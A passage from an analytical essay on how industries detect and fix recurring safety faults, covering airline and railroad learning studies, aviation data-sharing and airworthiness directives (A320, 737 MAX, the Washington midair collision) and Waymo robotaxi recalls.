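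The outcome was accidents and incidents per 100,000 departures, which averaged 4.07. Airlines whose earlier events had more varied causes later had fewer events. An increase of one standard deviation in the variety of causes within single events was associated with 0.88 fewer events per 100,000 departures. The same increase in variety across an airline's events was associated with 1.66 fewer, about two-fifths of the average. These estimates adjust for the number and severity of past events and for the airline's size, age and profitability. The effects were stronger when Haunschild and Sullivan left out 516 events with causes that airlines control least, as one would expect if the airlines were learning.

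One airline executive described how varied failures can teach more than repeated ones. His airline had two seemingly unrelated accidents within a year. In one, a pilot took off without de-icing the plane. In the other, mechanics fixed the problem that had triggered an engine warning light but forgot to replace the drive covers, and both engines lost oil in flight. The airline looked for a connection and found one in its emphasis on leaving on time. If both accidents had involved icing, it might have blamed the pilots and looked no further.

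Airlines learned much less from repetition. Having more events with a particular cause did not reduce an airline's later events with that cause, except among accidents that had only one cause. The earlier arithmetic assumed that engineers recognize a fault after a fixed number of events. That seems reasonable for a simple fault, but an airline can evidently have several events recorded under the same cause and still not prevent the next.

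The benefit of variety was concentrated in airlines that flew few types of aircraft. It held for every group except the large majors, such as American Airlines, which had the most diverse fleets. This is encouraging for the centralized case, because a robotaxi company that runs one driving program in many cities also combines a uniform design with varied experience. However, the contrast is less certain than it looks. When Haunschild and Sullivan split the airlines into two halves, the estimated effect was −0.47 for the less diverse fleets and −0.19 for the more diverse ones. The second estimate had a standard error of 0.78, so by itself it leaves open that the effect in the more diverse fleets could be just as large. Their model of all the airlines together provides better evidence, because the difference was statistically significant there.

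As the whole industry accumulated miles, accident rates fell at airlines with diverse fleets but not at those with less diverse fleets. Haunschild and Sullivan suggest that airlines with diverse fleets have specialized departments that study other airlines' accidents, or feel more pressure from regulators. But the industry's total mileage rises every year, so it also captures the effects of better technology and new rules.

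The 12 large majors had a much lower raw event rate than the 174 medium-sized regional airlines (1.18 compared with 8.78 per 100,000 departures), but size had no clear effect in the main model, which allowed for age, past events and other factors. Rates for small airlines also vary sharply, since a single incident moves an airline with 5,000 departures a year from 0 to 20 per 100,000.

The most serious confounder is the number of past events, because an airline with few events has few chances to show a variety of causes. The number of events and the variety of causes had a correlation of 0.82, which makes their effects hard to separate even in a large sample. Careful airlines may also give investigators fuller information, which would lead the reports to list more causes. In that case, variety would partly be a sign of a careful airline.

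The study examines variety in causes, not in aircraft designs, so it doesn't test whether several kinds of aircraft are safer than one. More varied causes were associated with fewer later errors by pilots, cabin crew, ground crew and mechanics, but not with fewer equipment failures. In a driverless fleet, the mistakes a driver would make become software faults, and it isn't clear whether the result for human errors or the one for equipment failures would apply to them.

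### When railroads learn from others

An airline or a railroad can have access to a rival's accident report without using it. Dahlin and Baum (2007), in *Aspiration performance and railroads' patterns of learning from train wrecks and crashes*, examined when companies do use such information. The outcome they studied was the cost of accidents at the largest US freight railroads from 1975 to 2001.

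A study of railroads compared each company's accident rate with its *aspiration level*, roughly the rate the company would consider satisfactory. When the rate departed from that level, the railroad benefited less from its own operating and accident experience and more from that of other railroads. A company close to its target tended to keep refining what it already did.

The benefit of pooled observation therefore depends on more than the size of the pool. In the earlier example of ten firms with the same fault, a warning from the first to find it reduced the average wait from 75 weeks to about 24. That reduction depends on the other nine acting on the warning. A firm that is content with its safety record may not look for the same fault in its own cars. This is less of a problem within a single owner's fleet, because its own engineers have to deal with the fault wherever it appears. But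 if the owner's overall accident rate is on target, it may take just as little interest in what happens to other companies.

Mergers and deregulation make the railroad evidence harder to interpret. The number of large US railroads fell considerably over the period, and each merger turned another company's experience into the merged railroad's own. Congress deregulated the industry in 1980, which changed prices, routes and investment while companies were learning from accidents.

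*My Accident or Yours?*, a later chapter by Dahlin and Baum, distinguishes four ways in which a railroad can learn from failure. It can analyse its own accidents, imitate what other railroads did after theirs, adopt the recommendations of an outside agency that investigated a particular accident, or come under new regulations based on patterns across the whole system. Regulations apply even to a railroad that is content with its record, and they give the regulator some of the power of a single authority while the railroads remain separate companies.

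### Separating ownership from design

Most of these comparisons conflate whether one owner runs the machines with whether the machines are alike. All four combinations exist, but in different industries and periods.

| | One design | Several designs |
|---|---|---|
| One owner | EDF, approximately | A US company that bought reactors of different types |
| Several owners | Concorde, flown by British Airways and Air France | US nuclear power before the sales |

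Lester and McCabe compared groups of reactors that differed in both ownership and design. The American sales concentrated the ownership of some reactors without changing their designs, but they also changed the owners' incentives.

The Concorde is only one case, but it shows how one owner can fail to adopt a lesson from another even when their machines are the same. As Haunschild and Sullivan recount, British Airways recommended changes to the aircraft's water deflector in 1995. After an Air France Concorde crashed in 2000, investigators found that Air France had not made them. A single owner could have changed every aircraft at once, but it could also have rejected the change for all of them.

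A better test would follow individual faults from one machine to another. After a valve fails at one reactor, for example, researchers could measure how much the same failure declines at other reactors with only the same owner, only the same design, or both. If the decline were just as large at reactors that shared only the design, pooled reports would be enough. If the failure declined only at reactors that shared both, separate owners would be missing something that the reports leave out.

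*Nuclear reactors' construction costs*, which compares France and the United States, comes close to this test for building reactors. Experience from earlier projects reduced costs only when the same architect-engineer, the firm that designs a plant and manages its construction, had built the same reactor model. But much of a construction team's skill may stay with its members, whereas an operator can send every other owner a written report of how a valve failed.

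## How aviation pools incidents and orders repairs

Like the nuclear operators after Three Mile Island, airlines have a routine for warning one another when one of them has a mishap. Regulators can also order the same repair for every aircraft of a type, whoever owns it. No single company runs the world's aircraft, so the industry's record is better evidence about pooling observations and requiring repairs than about having a single operator.

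### Who holds which power

In the United States, confidential reports and flight recordings first reveal many aviation errors. Pilots, mechanics and controllers can report their own honest mistakes without punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates US aviation and runs its air traffic control. Its *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes an airline crew that reported landing on a taxiway in 2017, at an airport with no control tower. A flooded electrical box had put out the runway lights, so the crew saw only the taxiway lights. A flight recording would have shown the landing but not what the pilots could see.

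Analysts combine such reports with flight data in the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS) program. The FAA and the industry launched it in October 2007 with seven airlines, and more than 220 operators have since joined, according to ASIAS. Members agree to use one another's sensitive data only for safety. They can compare their performance with an anonymous average, but ASIAS cannot make them change anything.

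The Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which the FAA and the industry formed in 1997, turns such findings into recommended measures. In one case, ASIAS analysts learned that pilots were growing used to false alarms from the system that warns them of nearby terrain. The analysts worked out what triggered the alarms, CAST proposed changes, and pilots then reported fewer false alarms. Airlines adopt CAST's measures voluntarily, but FAA inspectors check that each airline has considered the risks and can monitor those that haven't more closely.

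The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, investigates accidents and serious incidents, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, which the FAA can decline. If the fault is in the aircraft, the manufacturer designs the repair and notifies the airlines. The regulator can then issue an *airworthiness directive*, a legal order to correct an unsafe condition in a type of aircraft. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also has this power. The European rules cited in EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) prohibit anyone from flying an aircraft covered by a directive except as the directive allows.

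| Step | Who does it | Limit on their power |
|---|---|---|
| Observe | Crews, mechanics, controllers, airlines | See little of what happens at other companies |
| Pool and analyse | ASIAS | Cannot order a change |
| Propose common measures | CAST | Relies on airlines to adopt them |
| Investigate | NTSB | Can only recommend |
| Design the repair | Manufacturer | Cannot make it compulsory |
| Order the repair | FAA, EASA and other regulators | Binds only the aircraft and airlines under its authority |
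| Carry it out | Airlines | May not fly an aircraft that doesn't comply |
| Check compliance | National regulators | Depend on other countries to check theirs |

The regulator in the manufacturer's home region usually judges a design fault first, and other regulators follow. Airbus is European, so EASA wrote the order in the A320 case, and the FAA adopted it almost unchanged.

### The A320 flight computers

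On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet without a command from the pilots. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds, according to *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the BEA, France's accident investigation agency. The aircraft lost about 100 feet, 22 people had minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an unofficial archive of the board's records.

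JetBlue's technicians read the flight data recorder and traced the fault to an elevator aileron computer (ELAC), which turns commands into movements of the control surfaces. They replaced the computer, tested the system and found nothing else wrong, according to the airline's report quoted in AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. An airline working alone might have stopped there, but a new computer running the same software would have the same weakness, and only someone with access to the design could discover that.

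The NTSB opened an investigation the next day, and its investigators were present when specialists at Thales, the computers' manufacturer, examined them in France. On 28 November, 29 days after the event, Airbus told airlines to replace or modify the affected computers. EASA and the FAA made the instruction binding the same day. Airlines had to do the work before an aircraft's next flight, though they could fly it up to three times without passengers to reach a workshop.

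Airlines finished most of the modifications in a weekend. On 1 December, Airbus said that fewer than 100 aircraft still needed the modification, out of a total thought to be about 6,000 (Kamel, *Airbus says most of its 6,000 A320 jets modified after software issue*). The total is approximate because Airbus (2025) had announced only "a significant number". On 30 November, the regulator in the United Arab Emirates had confirmed that all its airlines had complied. In the United States, the order covered 2,007 aircraft, of which about 550 might need work (FAA, *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes*, 2026).

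At first, airlines didn't know exactly which aircraft had the fault. American Airlines counted about 340, then cut the number to 209 after Airbus clarified which configurations it meant, according to ch-aviation (2025). IndiGo had nearly finished fixing its 200 or so aircraft by the next morning without cancelling a flight, while Avianca stopped selling tickets for ten days. The FAA estimated three hours of labour per aircraft, or $255, excluding parts and lost flights.

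About two-thirds of the aircraft needed only a return to an earlier version of the software, which took around two hours, according to Reporter.gr's *Συναγερμός στην παγκόσμια αεροπλοΐα*, a Greek news report. Some of the others needed new hardware. Airbus had to establish that the recent version, L104, was vulnerable and the older one, L103+, was not, but it didn't have to write and test new code before the aircraft could fly again.

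The cause is less certain than the repair. Airbus said on 28 November that intense solar radiation could corrupt data the flight controls need. In its preliminary report in January 2026, the NTSB mentioned a concern with the design of the ELAC software, but only as a possible contributing factor. EASA still used the words "possible contributing factor" in July 2026, when it replaced the emergency order with a permanent one that also allows newer computers.

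Daniels (2026), in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?*, writes that a recent software release is suspected of making the computer vulnerable to single-event upsets, disturbances that radiation can cause in electronics. Experts disagree over whether radiation or a switch from one ELAC to the other caused the dive, according to AirlineGeeks' *Passengers Sue JetBlue, Airbus Over Sudden Midair Descent*. Both may have contributed if corrupted data triggered the switch. The passengers' lawsuit alleges that JetBlue already knew of a recurring fault, which, if true, means the system missed an earlier chance to find it.

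The case is good evidence for a shared design under a single authority. One diagnosis applied to thousands of aircraft, including those of airlines that had never seen the fault. It is weaker evidence for pooled observation, because Airbus reached its diagnosis after one dramatic event with good recordings, and the published accounts do not mention ASIAS. The shared design also let one update put thousands of aircraft at risk. But the A320 family has more than 11,300 aircraft, and those without the affected version could keep flying.

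### How much safer flying became, and why

The FAA has repeatedly cited a large fall in deaths as a success for cooperation between government and industry. Its *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016) gives two explanations for the fall. In one passage, the FAA credits CAST's cooperative approach with cutting the fatality risk in US commercial aviation by 83% over ten years. In another, it attributes the same fall, from 1998 to 2008, to CAST "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". The FAA repeated the second explanation in 2018.

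The sources also differ on which measure fell. ASIAS describes an 83% reduction in the *fatal accident rate*, which CAST reported in autumn 2007, before the end of the FAA's ten-year period. A fatal accident rate counts a crash that kills one passenger in a hundred the same as one that kills everyone aboard. *Fatality risk*, as statisticians often define it, is the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight will die, so the first crash would count for a hundredth as much as the second. The two measures are unlikely to fall by exactly the same percentage, so one of the sources may be using its term loosely.

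The White House commission set its target of a fivefold reduction in February 1997, after ValuJet and TWA crashes killed 340 people in 1996. If the comparison's baseline includes 1996, some of the improvement would probably have happened anyway, because an especially bad year is usually followed by a better one.

Fatal airline accidents are also rare enough for chance to affect the percentage. Suppose there were six in one period and one in another with the same number of flights. That is a fall of 83%, but the 95% confidence interval for the underlying change runs from a fall of more than 99% to a rise of 37%. If there were 60 accidents and then ten, the fall would still be 83%, but the interval would narrow to a fall of roughly 67% to 91%. A comparison over several years can therefore show a real improvement, but not its cause.

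ASIAS began only in 2007, too late to explain the 83% fall. CAST may have contributed, but it worked with the whole US industry, so there is no similar group of airlines without its advice to compare against. Airlines were also buying newer aircraft and installing better terrain warnings during the same years. The fall is consistent with large benefits from cooperation, but it doesn't measure them.

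Particular hazards that analysts followed from the data to a change, such as the false terrain alarms, provide better evidence. In 2014, CAST adopted its first measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without waiting for an accident or incident. By 2018, its members had adopted more than 100 measures, and the latest 22 came from ASIAS data.

### What the FAA knew about the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong between a binding order and an adequate repair. Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard. The aircraft had flight-control software called MCAS, which could repeatedly push the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

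Flight recorder data soon showed the false reading, and the FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November, nine days after the crash. But the directive changed only the instructions to pilots. If the nose kept dropping, they were to follow an existing procedure and switch off the motor that moves the horizontal tail. The only other crew known to have faced the fault had met it in the same aircraft the day before the crash, switched off the motor and landed safely.

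In December 2018, the FAA estimated that the MAX would have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if Boeing did not change the software. The estimate assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly, according to the US House committee that made it public a year later. Because the 15 crashes were spread over decades and thousands of aircraft, the estimate implied only a small risk for the few hundred MAXs then flying. The FAA let them keep flying while Boeing worked on the software.

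The FAA had therefore found the fault and expected it to cause deaths if it wasn't fixed. Its mistake was to rely too much on a temporary measure. The earlier calculation was based on the assumption that an interim restriction would prevent nine events in ten. The FAA made a similar assumption about pilots, but the record of two crews gave it little support.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. China's regulator grounded the MAX the next day, and the EU, the UK and several other countries followed on 12 March. The same day, the FAA said it had found no systemic performance problem and had no basis for a grounding. It grounded the MAX on 13 March, after improved satellite tracking and evidence from the crash site linked the two flights.

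The other regulators acted first because they required less proof. Two nearly new aircraft of the same type had crashed soon after take-off within five months, and these regulators treated that as reason enough to ground the rest. The FAA wanted data connecting the crashes. It had also certified the design, delegating much of the work to Boeing, and this may have made it harder for the agency to accept that the design was unsafe.

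Several regulators who can each ground an aircraft are more likely than one to stop a dangerous aircraft, but also more likely to stop a sound one, as with Sah and Stiglitz's parallel screeners. Their independence made no difference after the first MAX crash, because they followed the FAA's judgment. Deferring to the manufacturer's home regulator helped the A320 repair reach the whole world in three days, but with the MAX it led other countries to accept the same mistaken assumption about pilots as the FAA.

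Pooled US data could probably have added little before the second crash, because both crashes involved foreign airlines and the fault appeared only when a sensor failed. ASIAS does list a 2019 study of the risk that the MAX's tail would move without a command.

### Close encounters near Washington

On 29 January 2025, a US Army helicopter collided with a PSA Airlines regional jet half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was about to land on runway 33, and the helicopter was following Route 4, a charted path along the Potomac. A helicopter over the eastern shore at the route's maximum height of 200 feet would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on a normal approach. The two aircraft collided at about 278 feet. NTSB chairwoman Homendy (2026) presented the final report's analysis to Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*.

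Controllers kept helicopters and airliners apart mainly by asking the helicopter crews to look out for the jets. The Army crew twice reported having the jet in sight, but the recordings indicate that they never realized they were about to hit it. Several data systems already showed how often aircraft came close to each other near the airport.

| Record | What it showed | Use before the collision |
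|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports mentioning close calls between helicopters and airplanes, February 2020 to October 2024 | Airlines reviewed their own pilots' reports |
| Cockpit alarms telling pilots to climb or descend | About 15 a month within 10 nautical miles, April 2023 to March 2025 | ASIAS had access to ground recordings but did not monitor them |
| ARIA, an FAA system that detects risky encounters automatically | 390 encounters a month within 1 nautical mile and 400 feet of height, October 2021 to December 2024 | FAA staff reviewed the reports it generated; ASIAS did not monitor the encounters |
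| PDARS, an FAA database built from radar | 348 encounters within 500 feet and 4,067 within 1,000 feet, January 2018 to February 2025 | The FAA did not use it to count close encounters |

Over 39 months, ARIA's monthly average matches the total of 15,214 encounters that Homendy announced in March 2025, as FlightGlobal reported. The radar data also showed that 49% of helicopters on Route 4 had exceeded a height limit at least once, according to the investigators' presentation on safety data, *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Price, 2026).

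There were nearly 350 encounters within 500 feet for one collision. They were concentrated in a few places, including where the aircraft later collided, which made them very strong warning signs for an operator looking for a rare accident.

### Who failed to see and who failed to act

Some of the organizations did not see the danger. The Army did not participate in ASIAS, ask the FAA for data or analyse recordings from its own helicopters. The responsible brigade had no reports of near midair collisions on file. PSA belonged to ASIAS, but it had no access to the ARIA or radar data and often reviewed cockpit alarms months late.

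Helicopter operators often didn't know that their aircraft had set off an alarm in an airliner. When an operator's safety management system identifies a hazard, federal rules require the operator to notify anyone involved who could address it, but the FAA had no established process for telling those involved that such an event had occurred. One operator changed its procedures when it found out, which is good evidence that sharing more data would have prompted some action, though perhaps not enough to prevent the collision.

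The FAA was recording the error every day but did not recognize it as a sign of danger. Between June 2022 and May 2025, ARIA generated 874 reports of possible risk around the airport, and FAA reviewers classified none of them as a near midair collision. The reviewers mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they had no standard definition of when two aircraft were too close. A pass could be legal if the helicopter crew had agreed to watch for the jet, so a dangerous arrangement could produce thousands of encounters that looked compliant.

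Frontline staff had recognized the danger. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place in 2013, a group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. The proposal was not adopted, and they repeated it in later years. They also asked the FAA to mark the dangerous areas on the helicopter chart as "hotspots". The FAA refused because it used that term for places on the ground where aircraft might collide. It also could not show that it had reviewed the chart every year, as its own rules required.

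More pooling would have helped the Army and PSA see the danger, but the FAA managers who turned down the controllers already had the controllers' warnings. The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* makes a similar distinction. The probable cause includes the placement of the route, the FAA's failures to review it and to act on recommendations, and errors by the tower team and the helicopter crew. The report lists the lack of effective data sharing as a contributing factor.

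The FAA's Air Traffic Organization, which runs US air traffic control, is in some ways a single operator, unlike the rest of aviation. It controlled the traffic, approved the helicopter routes, held much of the data and decided which warnings mattered. An office within the FAA oversees its safety, but the controllers had nowhere else to take a proposal that their managers had ignored. By contrast, an airline that finds a fault in an airliner can go to the manufacturer, the manufacturer can warn every other airline, and a foreign regulator can keep the aircraft out of its airspace.

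Central control did make the repair quick once the FAA decided on it. The FAA restricted the airspace immediately after the collision. On 11 March 2025, the NTSB urged the agency to close part of Route 4 whenever certain runways were in use, and three days later the FAA removed that stretch from the charts altogether. The controllers had first asked for this more than eleven years earlier.

The same organization has also acted on pooled data. In Denver, ASIAS analysts helped a team study the risk of collisions between aircraft approaching parallel runways. In 2022, the FAA adopted an approach path that kept the aircraft further apart, but only after about a decade of work on the problem. One success and one disaster are too few to show how often the FAA acts on such evidence.

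An outside investigator can expose a regulator's failure to act but can't always make it act. The NTSB had long urged wider use of equipment that shows pilots the positions of nearby aircraft. In November 2024, the FAA told the board that existing requirements were adequate. The collision happened two months later. According to the board's simulation, the equipment could have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The alarm they received came about 20 seconds before impact and didn't indicate where the helicopter was.

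In December 2025, the FAA announced that it would replace its separate safety systems with one for the whole agency, to detect and reduce risks more consistently. That may help when one office holds data that another needs, but it doesn't give anyone outside the agency the power to overrule it. The NTSB recommended that the inspector general of the Department of Transportation, the FAA's parent department, audit how air traffic control manages safety and shares data, and publish the results.

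## Robotaxis and cars updated over the air

The controllers near Washington could see a danger but had no power to remove it. Waymo, by contrast, collects the recordings, writes the software, owns every car and can change them all within days. If a single operator corrects errors better than a divided industry, Waymo's record ought to show it. The company must tell NHTSA when it discovered and repaired each safety defect, and outsiders independently recorded some of the same events.

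### The school-bus fault

State laws require drivers to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and the folding stop sign on its driver's side is out. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on too early. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) to NHTSA, the fault came from an interaction between an old feature and a new one.

The old feature keeps Waymo's cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The new one, introduced in a release dated 20 August 2025, was a different method of predicting what other road users will do next. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and moved the car on. Bhattacharjee and Shi had warned about this kind of interaction between components.

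Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September. In the first known event, on 22 September, a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it before the stop arm had folded. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, an internal committee decided to issue a hotfix, an urgent change outside the normal release schedule. Waymo installed it in stages from 5 to 17 November on all 3,067 affected vehicles. The last installation came 56 days after the first known event, and 38 of those days passed before the committee made its decision.

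Waymo links the fault to 12 traffic citations between 25 September and 14 November. The fleet drives 2 million miles a week, so this is about one citation per 1.2 million miles. At that rate, a one-week trial of the August release on 5% of the fleet would have had a 92% chance of producing no citations. Milder events might have revealed the fault, but the dates fit the earlier calculation, since the first known event came after the release had reached most of the fleet.

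The August release introduced the fault, so Waymo could have removed it by going back to the previous version, as airlines did with most of the A320s. That would also have removed any other improvements in the release. Waymo wrote a fix instead, and its filing lists no restriction on driving near school buses in the meantime.

### Who noticed first

Waymo says its own field monitoring found the event of 22 September. The same day, a Waymo in Atlanta illegally passed a bus that was letting children off, according to CBT News (2025), and video of it reached the news. The two accounts may describe the same event. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason.

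Waymo only later identified the event of 22 September as the first, and it has not said when anyone at the company recognized a pattern. By the time its engineers analysed the rise in October, the video was public and local authorities had issued the first citations. The dates don't show whether Waymo would have found the fault just as soon without the video and the citations.

In *Information Request ID PE25013-1*, sent on 3 December 2025, NHTSA asked how Waymo had first learned of each incident and how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus. With the second figure, investigators could calculate the share of encounters that went wrong, which they can't do from mileage or a count of citations.

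Austin's school district had its own evidence from bus cameras that capture vehicles passing an extended stop arm. These cameras don't depend on Waymo's software or on the rules the company uses to find problems in its logs. If the software fails to recognize that a bus is loading, a log filter that relies on the same classification will also miss the event, but the bus camera will still record it.

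By late November, the district had documented 19 incidents and had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, NHTSA's head of defect investigations, emailed Waymo to ask whether it would comply with the district's request, whether a software fix existed and whether a recall would follow (*School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). By then the hotfix had been in every affected car for a week. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall on 2 December after reviewing, among other things, how often human drivers pass school buses improperly.

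Atlanta's schools recorded another six incidents, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo now operates in more than ten major cities, so a count from two school districts probably misses incidents elsewhere. Incidents could go unrecorded in cities whose school buses have no cameras.

### School-bus incidents after the repair

Austin's school district reported five more violations in November and one on 1 December, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas*. Some of the cars involved in November may not have had the hotfix yet, but all the cars had it by 1 December. In a statement quoted in Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*, the district called the updates "clearly not working as intended nor as quickly as required". It also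 held a data-collection day so Waymo could record its buses.

The best-documented later case has a different cause. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus picking up students. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance service a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) also reports that five other vehicles passed the bus. Two days later, the district reported another Waymo passing a bus on a special-needs route.

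In the January case, the car stopped correctly, then started moving again because of a person's answer. Recording more buses might help the software recognize their signals without asking a person, but the November hotfix corrected an unrelated mistake. NHTSA had already asked Waymo on 3 December to explain the role of remote assistance around school buses.

Two other facts suggest that the incidents had more than one cause. Waymo's engineers found the August fault while analysing increased rates of passing school buses, which implies that some cars had passed them before the increase. In the Atlanta video, the car came from a side street to the right of the bus, crossed in front of it and turned left around it, which differs from stopping for a bus and then moving out of its way. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the software may have had a poor view of it.

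The two districts' 25 incidents can't be compared directly with Waymo's 12 citations, because Waymo counted citations that it traced to one fault, while the districts counted every illegal pass they knew of, whatever the cause. Part of the gap comes from events that led to no citation, as on 22 September, and part probably comes from other faults. An engineer can fairly close a case once the cause is fixed, but the school district still has a problem as long as cars illegally pass its buses.

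On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it had identified happened after the software fix was complete, and it will now look for their causes. The agency has not published the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

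Most of the incidents came after the repair, but the repair could still have greatly reduced their rate, because the later period is much longer. The faulty release was in general use for about nine weeks, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between the end of the repair and the new query. If incidents had fallen to a quarter of their earlier weekly rate, and NHTSA counted them over the whole period, the two periods would have the same number. The fleet also grew, which would add incidents even at the same rate per car. NHTSA's finding still shows that the repair did not end the problem.

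Waymo replied that it had improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. Before the repair, the cars drew 12 citations in about seven weeks. There were about 21 school weeks from April to early November 2026. By the rule of three, 21 weeks without a citation put the upper limit on the citation rate at one every seven weeks, a twelfth of the earlier rate. This supports Waymo's claim if cities watched for violations and issued citations as consistently as before. It doesn't show how many violations went uncited.

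### A restriction in one day

Waymo reacted much faster to the April 2026 flood, which Transport Topics reported was in San Antonio, than to the school buses. But the restriction it imposed that day did not change the software, so a car that reached a flooded high-speed road could still slow down without stopping.

The restriction was quick to apply because it needed only weather data and maps. School buses are harder to avoid because they stop on ordinary streets all over a city. The restriction Austin asked for would have taken the cars off the road for part of every school day.

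Waymo's April flood restrictions applied to faster roads at times of elevated risk, so they might not cover a sudden flood on a slower street or in a place the forecast had missed. In May, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

Reinstalling older software would not have fixed the flood defect either. Waymo told NHTSA that the defect affected software dating back to March 2022. The school-bus fault was a regression, in which a new release broke something that had worked before, whereas the flood defect was a long-standing gap that apparently came to light only when a car met the right conditions.

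### Two recalls for closed freeway lanes

Within seven months, Waymo restricted its cars' driving because of problems with freeway construction, made a repair, and then restricted driving again. On 11 April 2026, a car in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into a planned construction zone, and five more such events followed on 19 April, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). A company committee began reviewing the events the next day. It restricted freeway driving until staff had improved how the company tracked and responded to closures.

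On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee restricted freeway driving again the next day, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes. Elliot Slade, a passenger that month, told CBS News that his car sped up as it passed construction signs and lights. Police chased it until it left the highway.

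Waymo found that the software sometimes failed to recognize a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. The second cause resembles the school-bus fault, because in both cases the software ranked a sensible aim, such as avoiding a hazard or letting a bus through, above a more important one.

The waiting-time formula treats events as independent, but the 13 events of April and May came in groups, on only three dates. Cars with the same software met the same kind of closure on the same day and made the same mistake. In principle, a single operator should do best in such cases, because it can warn the other cars as soon as the first one goes wrong. Waymo's committee acted within a day of the second and third groups, but a warning would have had to arrive within minutes or hours to help the cars that followed.

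Between the two recalls, from 16 to 29 June, Waymo installed a software fix that recognized construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and gave remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. Freeway trips resumed on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that the new recall lists eight closed-lane events between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways. It cited three cars that had entered a closure on US Route 101 and a car that had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic. The three cars entered the closure on 5 November, according to *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state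 freeways* (Associated Press, 2026). The DMV noted that these events had followed an earlier restriction and Waymo's corrective actions.

Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the autumn events. It stopped freeway trips in its other markets only after the California ban, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 19 November it filed the second recall, which covered 4,488 vehicles, but had not finished a repair.

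The number of events barely changed, from 13 in 38 days in the spring to 11 in 40 days in the autumn. The rate may still have fallen, because Waymo restricted freeway driving for part of the spring, had a larger fleet by autumn and had expanded its California service area in August. Measuring the repair's effect would require knowing how many closures the cars encountered and how many they entered. Waymo attributes the autumn events to unusual circumstances, so they may also have had a different cause from the spring events.

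In June, Waymo itself decided when its cars were ready to return to the freeway. In California, the DMV now makes that decision, and it wants evidence that the cars can handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so engineers can see how the software handles a closure while a person is there to take over. If the cars encountered 3,000 closures and entered none, the rule of three would give 95% confidence that they enter fewer than one in 1,000. Test drivers can seek out closures, so they could reach 3,000 much sooner than cars on ordinary trips.

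Waymo filed another recall the same day, for intersections where an officer directs traffic. According to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026), a car stopped on 8 May 2026 when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer, and the car moved forward and hit another vehicle. Waymo began installing a repair in mid-September and, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, finished on 6 November, almost six months after the crash. Even when an operator can update every car in a day, deciding what to send may take months.

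| Case | First known event | Restriction | Repair | Recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | None in the recall filing | 5–17 November 2025 | 1 December, 12 and 14 January, and others in NHTSA's count |
| San Francisco blackout | December 2025 | Service suspended during the outage | Update announced days later | No similar outage reported |
| Freeway construction zones | 11 April 2026 | After 20 April, and again on 19 May | 16–29 June 2026 | Closed-lane events from October |
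| Flooded faster roads | 20 April 2026 | Same day | Still in development in May 2026 | Cars entered flooded streets in May |
| Officers directing traffic | 8 May 2026 | None reported | Mid-September to 6 November 2026 | None reported by the end of November |
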